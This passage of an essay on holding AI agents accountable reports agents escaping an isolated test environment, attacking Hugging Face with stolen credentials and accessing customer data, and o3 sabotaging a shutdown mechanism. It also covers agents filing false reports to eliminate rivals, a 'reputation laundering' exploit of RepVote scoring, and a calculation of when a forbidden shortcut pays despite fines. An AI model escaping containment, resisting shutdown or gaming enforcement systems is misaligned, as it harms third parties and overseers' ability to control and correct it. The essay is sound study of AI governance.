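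Naming a safety lead worked much better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any file. This closed the gap for most models in the sepsis task, though unevenly. The most reliable arrangement was to name a safety lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

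Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for much less of the gap in the news task, where they consistently explained part of it for only one model. Another Claude model judged the behaviours from the agents' records and had access to the outcome of each run. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced what it searched for.

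Karim and Joan's case suggested that blame needs a rule both sides recognise, and the safety lead's success fits this. A programmer who has built one part as instructed can fairly tell a critic that the fault behind the missed patients lies elsewhere. Once the manager makes one agent responsible for the finished program, that agent has a definite duty to fulfil or neglect. In these teams, assigning the duty improved the agents' conduct even though nobody had threatened to punish neglect.

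## Can agents report and penalise one another without abusing the power?

Joan could reproach Karim without involving a manager or police officer. Most human sanctions come from peers, so an equivalent for machines needs agents that enforce norms as well as agents that follow them. Peer enforcement, in which agents report or penalise one another's violations, also has a practical advantage. A platform with thousands of agents can't afford to have a strong model read everything they do, but the agents already read much of one another's output. However, an agent that can punish a rival for breaking a rule may also punish a rival that has done nothing wrong.

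### Reporting a rival

Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt studied this problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds. In the first, agents advertise products on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post each round. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake whose stock recovers unless they overfish. Each environment has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Any agent can report another and give a reason, and an agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the run.

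Half the agents in each run were bad actors, of one of four kinds. Ye and Steinhardt trained the first kind on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. The other three kinds had hostile instructions. The mildest instructions told them to win at all costs, the next hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the last told them outright to do so.

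At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. When the trained bad actors took part, it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot environments. These bad actors had never practised filing reports, but many of their reports were false. One advertiser reported another "because their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine".

Advertisers benefit from false reports because the number of votes is fixed, so removing any rival, honest or not, leaves more votes for the rest. If 16 advertisers share 64 votes, each gets 4 on average, and after one is removed the other 15 get about 4.3. The gain is small, but an advertiser loses nothing by reporting.

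On the lake it matters much more whom an agent reports. The stock can grow by at most 225 fish a round, so 12 agents could each take about 19 a round indefinitely. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses up nearly half of that growth and may ruin the fishery for everyone. Even a selfish agent therefore does best by reporting the heaviest fishers, and the trained bad actors' reports were mostly accurate. A higher rate of offending on the lake doesn't explain this accuracy, because the language model that judged violations for Ye and Steinhardt found them in 55% of the fishing agents and 56% of the chatbots.

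The explanation fits the chatbots less well. A chatbot wins about half its matches on average however many rivals remain, so it gains only by removing the stronger ones. The instructions also told every chatbot, in a single sentence, to think about its place on the leaderboard and about whether to report its last opponent, which may have led it to connect the two. The agents also don't seem to have calculated their gains closely. The rate of false reports hardly changed between groups of 16 and 64, although removing one advertiser out of 64 gains the others very little.

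Self-interest also didn't stop some kinds of bad actors from filing false reports. When instructed to win at all costs, the fishing agents filed so many that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the first mechanism Naive and compare it with four others.

The second, Checked, has a small language model read the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but the platform has to run the model for every report, and a reporter whose accusation fails can try again in the next round.

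Backfire removes the reporter if the accusation fails. This soon eliminates persistent false accusers, which also reduces the number of checks needed. But it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake, or an agent whose correct report the small model wrongly rejects.

RepVote gives every agent a reputation score based on how many of its past reports passed a check. When an agent files a report, the platform adds the agent's score to a running total against the target, and it runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. New agents start with a score of 2/3, so the platform checks their first report immediately. After each check, it updates the score of everyone who contributed to the total. An agent that repeatedly makes false accusations loses the ability to trigger checks, but an honest agent that makes an occasional mistake does not.

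EscRepVote is the same except that each false report costs the reporter more than the one before. This addresses a weakness in RepVote's formula.

### How to launder a reputation

An agent's score under RepVote is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. The score estimates the chance that the agent's next report is true, starting as if it had already filed two true reports and one false one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a very similar formula for rating strangers who trade online.

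An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. If just under a third of its reports are false, its score settles above the starting value, and it can keep accusing innocent agents indefinitely. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. Counting each false report k times reduces the share of false reports an agent can make without losing reputation overall, to one in seven when k = 3. EscRepVote counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on, which replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + ... + f).

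Suppose an agent has filed ten true reports and ten false ones, and k is 3.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Reports needed to trigger a check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | 12 ÷ (3 + 10 + 10) | 0.52 | 2 |
| Fixed extra penalty | 12 ÷ (3 + 10 + 30) | 0.28 | 3 |
| Escalating penalty | 12 ÷ (3 + 10 + 165) | 0.07 | 10 |

An agent can report the same target only once per round, so under the escalating rule this agent would need ten of the 15 rounds to get one rival checked.

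Ye and Steinhardt prove that, with escalation, the score of any agent that files a constant share of false reports, however small, eventually falls to zero. They present this as a strength, because no mixture of true and false reports can keep a liar's score up. But the proof also applies to an honest agent that is wrong one time in twenty. Its score would be 0.68 after 100 reports, slightly above where it started, but would fall to 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations were too short for this to matter much, but on a real platform the most experienced honest reporters could end up with very little influence.

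### Which mechanism worked best?

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well a mechanism removed agents that had broken a norm while sparing the others. They did this for each of the 12 combinations of three environments and four kinds of bad actor. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

No mechanism came first in all 12 combinations. Backfire came first in five, EscRepVote in four, Checked in two and RepVote in one. Backfire's five wins all involved bad actors whose instructions hinted at abusing reports or demanded it, and these agents made so many false accusations that they got themselves removed. With the trained chatbots, however, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result of all. EscRepVote came second in seven more combinations and never scored below 1.77. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12. Naive scored below 1 in five combinations,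 and Checked beat it in eleven and tied with it in the other.

A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad actors it will face should therefore probably choose EscRepVote. But small differences in the rankings mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tried four values of k, with four runs for each, the score for one chatbot combination went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64 as k increased, which they attributed to chance.

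These scores show which agents the platform removed, but not whether the remaining agents behaved any better. Agents saw a list of those banned, but they weren't told who had reported whom or which reports had failed. A loss of reputation reduced the damage an agent's false reports could do, but the agent never learned of the loss, so it had no reason to become more honest.

### Mistakes, excuses and forgiveness

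Like a model in training, an accused agent in these simulations cannot offer an excuse, because the checking model reads the accuser's reason but gets no reply from the accused. The penalty is also the same for trivial and serious violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future mechanisms could suspend agents temporarily or limit how often they act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar approach where agents with a poor reputation are supervised more closely and can handle only smaller transactions.

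The reputation scores partly separate mistakes from malice by counting false reports, since one may be a mistake but repeated ones suggest a habit. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it treats a careless agent like a dishonest one and is too lenient on an agent that lies once, when it matters most. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for agents that debate the answer to a question, excludes a response if the software can't find an answer in it, but doesn't treat this as a sign of malice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also describes a harder case, in which a trustworthy agent loses its good reputation by faithfully carrying out a user's malicious instructions.

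In EscRepVote, a false report also counts against an agent for as long as the record lasts. Jøsang and Ismail had already included a remedy in 2002, which they called a forgetting factor. Each time new feedback arrives, the system multiplies the weight of all earlier feedback by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.9, a bad report counts for 35% of its original weight after ten more reports arrive. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses the same method for language-model agents that negotiate with one another.

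Forgetting old records would protect an honest agent with a thousand past reports, but it would also let an abuser wait for its record to fade, if it couldn't return sooner under a new name. Forgetting is also a poor substitute for forgiveness because it requires nothing of the offender, whereas forgiveness in Strawson's sense responds to a change of attitude.

An agent's apology may or may not indicate such a change. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model how they had supposedly treated each other in the previous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate.

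After betraying a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised and then cooperated at least 96% of the time. Their partners cooperated less often, 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated more often if it had apologised (73%) than if it hadn't (41%). When two copies of Mistral Large 3 had betrayed each other, the model cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it hadn't (94%).

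Restoring an agent's reputation whenever it apologised would therefore be a mistake with some models, and a platform's operators would have to find out which ones. Compensation didn't solve the problem. When Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents accept a penalty to reduce their partner's, compensated apologies after a betrayal led to mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not with Claude or Mistral.

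### Who punishes the non-punishers?

Agents lost nothing by reporting one another in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, but enforcing a norm usually leaves the enforcer worse off in some way, as when offenders in the simulated town took revenge. Agents don't seem eager to accept such losses. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their own group should have and proposed many penalties over 30 runs. All of these were for an administrator to impose, and none required an agent to give up something of its own to punish another.

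Giving agents the power to punish doesn't ensure that they will use it well. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the public goods game with small open models. Final contributions fell significantly when punishment was available in four of the nine models he could compare. The models that spent most on punishment tended to show the largest falls, and the two that never punished anyone showed no change. This agrees with Teo's results for the Qwen models, some of which punished the most generous members of their groups.

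One way to get people to enforce a norm is to punish those who don't. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried a metanorm with eight agents who split restaurant bills. Some agents, the "moralists", always ordered the cheap meal, and scolded both those who ordered the expensive one and those who failed to scold the people ordering it. After each meal, an agent might copy another's strategy, and was more likely to if the other had done better.

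The agents who ordered expensive meals died out when the experimenters made the target of a scolding lose three or six times as much as the scolder, but took over when the experimenters let the language model set the losses. There were only six simulations, a formula determined who copied whom, and the agents followed the strategies in their instructions perfectly. The result therefore supports making penalties large enough, but it doesn't show that agents would choose to become moralists.

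Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, left more decisions to the agents. Seven GPT-4 agents each took a test, on which they could gain about 30 points by cheating, and then discussed the results. All of them could see who had cheated. An agent could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another. In one set of ten runs, the researchers instructed all the agents to be highly bold and vengeful.

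In two of these runs nearly everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were punished for it. The others considered such punishment to be "behavior that disrupted order". In two more, an honest agent punished a cheater, and another cheater punished the honest agent in return. Horiguchi and colleagues say in their summary that agents developed a norm of punishing those who don't punish cheating, but in these four runs agents punished those who did. The instructions asked for vengeful agents, so the runs are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this.

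Antisocial punishment is common among people too. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites public goods experiments with sixteen groups of participants. In some groups, antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of having punishment, and it was harsher where the rule of law was weaker. Anagnou and Salge note that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whether or not the behaviour does any good. If most agents on a platform mislead their customers, they may punish an agent that complains.

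Ye and Steinhardt's better mechanisms offer some protection against this, because a majority can report an honest agent but can't remove it unless the checking model finds that it broke a written norm. This protection depends on the accuracy of the checking model, which was very small in their simulations. A clever agent might also write posts or accusations designed to fool the checking model, which Ye and Steinhardt did not test.

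## Who or what is there to sanction, and what can it lose?

Removal was a real penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations because each agent had a single identity and could win votes or catch fish only under that identity. Joan's reproach relies on similar facts about Karim. There is only one of him, he is the same person on Sunday as on Saturday, and he would rather keep her friendship. An artificial agent outside a simulation may meet none of these conditions. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, a copy may last only a few minutes, and it may be indifferent to losing anything a court or a platform could take away.

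### Four targets for one attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

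Anyone who wanted to punish the culprit could target the running copy, the weights, the account or the company. A running copy is a model at work on one task, with its instructions and everything it has read and written so far. All copies of a model have the same weights. The account is the identity an agent uses to log in, pay and collect ratings. The company is whoever trains or runs the agent, in this case OpenAI. Most penalties affect only one or two of these.

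| Penalty | Running copy | Weights | Account | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the program | Ends | No change | Stays open | Loses a test run |
| Retraining the model | Carries on as before | Change | Stays open | Pays for the work |
| Banning the account | Loses access | No change | Closes | Hardly affected |
| Fining the company | Carries on as before | Change only if staff retrain the model | Stays open | Loses money |

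Stopping one copy would have left hundreds of others running, and each would have ended anyway when its test was over. Retraining affects every later copy, including those that would never have harmed anyone. A ban could have punished the wrong party. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials. Closing the account would therefore have locked out its rightful holder. A fine does nothing to the agents directly, but it gives OpenAI's staff a reason to stop copies and retrain models.

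It is also unclear whether a copy loses anything when somebody stops it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses experiments in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but the models may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a machine learns that it is the only copy and fights for its life.

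The answer affects what developers should promise. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to make them less likely to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can reduce resistance only if the agent's goals belong to the weights. Preserving the weights does not help an agent whose goal belongs to a single conversation.

One thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why the choice of target matters. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and may sign over her money to Betty first. A penalty then deters them only if it reaches both. Seven hundred copies pursuing one shared score would resemble the devoted twins, while copies that each wanted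 a score of their own would resemble the indifferent ones. The two groups might behave in exactly the same way.

Mixed groups are even harder to sanction. In another of their stories, an assistant meant to speed up a home internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap helpers. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the helpers no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the connection.

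### Deletion, insurance and arrested ships

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed penalties for artificial agents in 2004. They counted something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. Whether a thing meets these conditions depends on how much detail the description includes, so a swarm could be one agent in one description and 700 in another. An agent that causes harm is "accountable" for it, in the thin sense that it is the source of the harm, even if it has no mind. They suggested modifying such an agent, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without a backup.

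All three measures would work even on an agent that didn't mind anything done to it, because they prevent further harm without having to deter anyone. But somebody has to notice the agent and find every copy. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November.

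Deletion also does nothing for the victim. The philosopher List finds a better model in companies, and tentatively argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) that AI systems might likewise bear responsibility themselves under certain conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents, somebody had arranged to take over the liability, or both. Financial guarantees and insurance can ensure that there is money to cover the liability.

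Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that demanding moral agents asks too much of engineers, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that a transfer of liability works only by applying independently justified rules about group responsibility, so AI needs no special rules. This seems right for Ruth's brokerage. If the firm has agreed to answer for its agent, she can claim her £40,000 on the same principles as if a clerk had misled her.

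Insurance is better at compensating people for harm than at deterring it. Once the brokerage has paid its premium, another misled customer costs it little unless the insurer raises the premium after each claim. The agent pays no premium. Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider giving some agents money of their own. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a court could sanction an agent without anyone having to think it conscious or give it a vote. One precedent is the *peculium*, a fund with which Roman slaves could trade on their owner's behalf. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An agent might similarly need registered capital or insurance before it could do business. The fund might still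 be too small to cover a loss. If the brokerage's agent had £10,000 behind it and the brokerage owed nothing more, Ruth would still be £30,000 short.

Maritime law is another precedent. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest it and sell it if nobody pays. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software in the same way. Seizing the money should work. Arresting the software would be less effective, because the agent's operator can start another copy, whereas a shipowner who wants the vessel back has to come to court.

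To make copying less useful, Leibo and colleagues would have agents register, and have the providers of models, networks and computing turn away any agent that had lost its registration. They compare this with medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. New agents from a sanctioned operator could start on probation or inherit a bad reputation from the agent that created them. They also describe a version in which an offender's supervisors and fellow agents face closer monitoring, which would give them a reason to watch one another but also to keep quiet about what they saw.

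### A company run by software

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company for AI agents to run, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It would work roughly like this:

1. A human owner enters the A-corp in a public register.
2. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.
3. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, with which it can act for the A-corp.
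4. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100.
5. Banks and other businesses check an agent's permission against the register before they deal with it.
6. If an agent acting for the A-corp breaks a contract or harms somebody, the A-corp pays.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to organize themselves, so nobody would have to decide how many agents there were. A manager that gives wide powers to an agent with different goals may lose the A-corp's money, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and computing power. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, so a fine could influence them. The owner would normally lose no more than the A-corp was worth, though a court could demand more from an owner who had underfunded it, used it for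 fraud or ordered the harm.

This sorting could harm bystanders, because an A-corp may injure many people before it goes bankrupt. The scheme also works much better for contracts than for break-ins. A bank can require a valid permission before it sends money, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and would probably not have presented their own. Arbel and colleagues want to make registration compulsory and penalise businesses that fail to check it, but this helps only when the victim knows it is dealing with an agent.

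It is also somewhat unclear whose money is at stake, because the human owner can withdraw the A-corp's assets as profit and close it down. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner has no natural reason to let an agent spend the money on its own goals, though an owner might allow this as a kind of salary.

### Can an agent without fear have something to lose?

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a dilemma for any attempt to discipline agents with penalties. By default, agents do not explicitly value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Engineers might be able to give them these values, but an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and an agent that cares about its own freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. If the brokerage pays its agent a commission so that it has something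 to forfeit, the agent has one more reason to tell Ruth that she can withdraw her money at any time.

Kolt adds that many failures come from a lack of competence. If a customer-service agent gets a company's policy wrong because the situation is unfamiliar, the threat of losing a deposit won't teach it the policy. At best, the threat might make the agent more willing to admit that it doesn't know.

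Arbel and colleagues reply to the first half of the dilemma that a penalty needs only an agent that pursues a goal and changes course when one route becomes harder, as agents already do when a tool fails or a computer is slow. The agent doesn't have to feel fear or pain, or love money. Even bacteria, they point out, move towards nutrients and away from toxins. Nearly every goal takes money and computing, so an agent that keeps a warehouse stocked has a reason to avoid a fine that would leave it unable to buy stock. The experiments with language models fit this view fairly well, since penalties influenced the profit-seeking company but not Anchor.

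But an agent that values money only as a means will ignore any fine that leaves it enough for its task. Suppose it has 100 units and needs 60 to finish. Honest methods succeed 50% of the time, and a forbidden shortcut 90%. A fine of 30 leaves the agent with 70, so the fine gives it no reason to avoid the shortcut, even if detection is certain. Karim, by contrast, would mind losing £30 however much he had left.

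A fine of 50 would leave the agent too little to finish. The shortcut then succeeds only if nobody detects it, with a probability of

0.9 × (1 − chance of detection).

If the chance of detection is 30%, this comes to 63%, and cheating is still the better plan. Honest work is better only if the chance of detection is above about 44%. Raising the fine to 100 would make no difference, because the agent can't do worse than fail.

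The calculation also assumes the fine arrives before the task ends. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A copy that existed only for a test in July had nothing left to lose in November, unless it had a goal that outlasted the test. An A-corp would help a little because its funds would outlast any one copy, but a copy whose only goal was to finish its own task would have no reason to protect them.

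The reply does less to resolve the second half of the dilemma, and may even make it worse. If money and computing are useful for nearly every goal, then nearly every goal gives an agent some reason to keep its money from its owner and to avoid shutdown. Safety researchers have long seen this as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues see it as a way for the law to influence agents. They argue that an agent with a lawful way to acquire resources has less to gain from breaking the law, and that other A-corps would have a reason to help stop any that broke it. They add that a stolen copy of a model, like DNA in a test tube, can do nothing until somebody supplies it with computing.

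This is reasonable as long as the law controls the resources an agent needs, but freezing an account matters much less if the agent can take those resources anyway. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

### Why California sued the company

So far, the law has mostly been applied to the people behind the agents rather than to the agents themselves. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack, but named no agent as a defendant. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted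 to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, Xinhua reports, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July.

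California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its unfair competition law, as well as restitution and any profits from the violations. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would come to $200,000 for each defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while a million would come to $2.5 billion. The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. These may matter more than the money, because changes to how the company tests and monitors its models would affect the agents themselves.

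Sanctions of this kind become harder to apply if people accept that the agents were to blame. An AIhub article warns that mislabeling a system's independence as moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility. The risk is greatest where an agent's liability would replace the company's. Ruth's brokerage could put its sales agent into an A-corp with very little money, take out the profits each month, and set up a new A-corp when the lawsuits arrived. Arbel and colleagues mention that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime.

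Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already pursue owners who abuse a company in this way, and that liability for agents would often add to people's liability rather than replace it. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, they say, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. This is a good reason to want a way to sanction the agent itself. But prison would deprive the employee of a life outside work, whereas everything an A-corp can lose may have come from its owner. A fine on the A-corp could then amount to a smaller fine on the owner.

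Company liability also has gaps. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it, and each can argue that it didn't foresee what the agent would do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled a bill in October 2026 that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). The bill would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not help Ruth, because the agent that misled her didn't hack into anything.

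### Agents without owners

California could sue because it knew whose agents they were. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, asks what anyone could do about an agent that belonged to nobody. Lopez imagines an agent, Lucy, that has set up a digital wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Lopez says that nobody has yet documented such an agent, but that no current technology would prevent one.

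Leibo and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running after its owner dies. Other owners may hide behind anonymous shell companies. A rule that every agent must have a responsible human owner would not help a victim who couldn't find the owner. Leibo and colleagues therefore think the law will need to treat some agents as legal persons, so that courts have something to sanction.

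Their argument makes a convincing case for letting courts seize an ownerless agent's money and shut it down, but a less convincing one for giving the agent duties, since a court can take control of property without assuming that the property has any. Most such agents would also still have people connected to them. Somebody rents out Lucy's server and can switch it off, and a dead owner's heirs may inherit the agent. Tracing an agent's owner may also become easier. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project meant to let people check who is behind an agent, much as they can with a website, though an owner who wanted to stay hidden would have good reason not to use it.

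An ownerless agent may also be doing something useful. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, or that directs payments that a network depends on. If its owner died and it later began to cause harm, removing it would also hurt everyone who relied on it. Kolt raises the same problem for any agent in a high-stakes setting, where termination could cause large economic losses. A court might do better to appoint a human guardian, who could correct the agent while it kept working.

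## Do human practices themselves ask for more than outward conformity?

A court could seize an agent's money without deciding whether the agent was responsible for anything. Many philosophers would say the agent was not responsible, because they think responsibility takes consciousness, empathy or a grasp of moral reasons. Gogoshin (2021) replies in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that people don't ask this much of one another. If praise and blame only require people to behave properly, a machine that behaves properly meets the same standard, whatever goes on inside it.

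### From praise and blame to a responsible robot

Gogoshin takes from Strawson the idea that we find out what a responsible agent is by looking at how people hold one another responsible. Her argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A responsible agent is the kind of agent that praise and blame pick out and help to produce.
2. People can't observe one another's reasons, so praise and blame respond to behaviour.
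3. Praise and blame also shape only behaviour, because disapproval stings and approval is pleasant.
4. What they pick out and produce is therefore the ability to follow a community's norms reliably.
5. A robot could have this ability by design.
6. Such a robot would be a responsible agent.

If the moral community consists of all responsible agents, the robot would belong to it too. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether anyone can build such a robot, but she takes self-driving cars as a hopeful sign. A better version of the brokerage's agent that warned every customer about the lock-in might qualify, even if it did so only because its designers had built it to.

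Gogoshin distinguishes responsibility from moral autonomy, which means doing the right thing because it is right. Karim would show moral autonomy if he helped Joan because she needed help, but not if he helped only because he feared her reproach. Gogoshin values moral autonomy in people but doesn't want it in robots, because Gogoshin thinks autonomous robots would pursue their own flourishing, possibly at the expense of ours.

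Her conclusion is a poor fit for the machines people want to blame. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability that makes someone responsible, even though others treat them as responsible. On this view, a career swindler isn't responsible for his swindles. An agent that regularly misled customers wouldn't be responsible for misleading Ruth either, while a perfectly honest agent would be responsible but would have done nothing to blame it for. People do blame swindlers, which is a difficulty for an argument that treats their practices as evidence of who is responsible.

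### Is behaviour all that people look for?

Joan can see that Karim has turned up to carry boxes, but she can't see why. Gogoshin adds that people seldom ask about the reasons for good behaviour. If Karim comes only to impress Joan's sister, Joan will probably thank him just as warmly. People do ask for reasons when something has gone wrong, but the answers are unreliable, since wrongdoers often make up respectable explanations afterwards. Gogoshin also thinks motives generally affect how people punish but have little effect on their initial reaction.

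People may treat behaviour as evidence of something else they care about, just as a doctor takes a patient's temperature to detect an infection she can't see directly. We can tell what people were looking for from how they react when they turn out to be wrong. If Joan discovers that Karim came to find out where she keeps her jewellery, she will take back her thanks, even though he still moved her boxes. If she learns that he missed the move because he was in hospital, she will stop resenting him altogether, not just let him off more lightly. Similarly, Stuart and Kneer's participants judged the pollution mainly by whether Jarvis knew about it.

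Gogoshin has since conceded, in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), that motives matter, especially in theory, and that people want explanations even though an explanation may be false. She also cites the psychologists Crockett, Everett and Pizarro, who wrote in 2017 that people prefer to trust those whose moral decisions are guided by emotions such as guilt and empathy. They argued that even if a machine copied human moral judgements perfectly, people would still know that it hadn't reached them for human reasons. If that knowledge makes people trust the machine less, they want more from it than outward conformity.

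Her best evidence that people overlook what goes on inside an agent concerns control. If two drivers are equally drunk and only one hits a child, people blame that driver far more, though only luck separates the two. In experiments, people have also held vicious wrongdoers responsible while believing that earlier causes determined what they did. So outcomes matter, and people don't always insist that a wrongdoer could have acted differently. But both drivers were reckless, and many people would feel sorry for a careful driver who hit a child running into the road.

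A machine's behaviour is in one way weaker evidence of its motives than a person's. Joan can guess at Karim's motives by thinking about her own, because he resembles her, but a language model might write the same apology for quite different reasons. The evidence can also be stronger, because the brokerage can run tests that Joan can't. She can't rerun Saturday, but the brokerage can put its agent through the conversation with Ruth a thousand times, changing only whether a supervisor seems to be watching. If the agent mentions the lock-in only when it seems to be watched, the brokerage has learned a good deal about why it is honest.

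### Is blame a kind of conditioning?

Gogoshin argues that blame shapes only behaviour, using a case much like Karim's. A man promises to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never minded, so the friend's resentment isn't what makes it wrong. The man also knew he ought to keep his promise. On Gogoshin's account, the resentment therefore doesn't make him more sensitive to the moral reason he ignored. He learns from it that he now owes his friend an apology, and it gives him a selfish reason to behave better next time, because being resented hurts.

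After enough reproaches, Karim may turn up without thinking about what Joan would say, and it may be impossible to tell whether he now cares about promises or has simply formed a habit. Gogoshin concludes that through praise and blame "we are programming one another" to follow rules. She adds that this programming is patchy, since it applies directly only to past acts that somebody has noticed. It may even distract people from moral reasons, because someone afraid of embarrassment may think less about the harm they could cause.

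Resentment can teach people about the wrong they have done, even though Gogoshin is right that it isn't what makes breaking a promise wrong. Karim knew he had promised, but he may not have thought about what four flights of stairs would do to Joan's sister until Joan told him on Sunday. Reproaches often contain information like this. Gogoshin calls this kind of influence indirect and objects that it can't guarantee any particular result. Conditioning can't guarantee one either, since some people who are fined for speeding do it again.

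She also argues that the evidence favours her account, because people can observe behaviour but not thoughts. But the two accounts predict different behaviour. If Karim has learned only from the sting of reproach, he should become more reliable when someone might reproach him. If he has understood what he did to Joan, he should also change how he acts in situations that look quite different. For example, he should warn a colleague in good time that he can't cover her shift, even when he has an excuse ready.

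### Can blame teach people why something is wrong?

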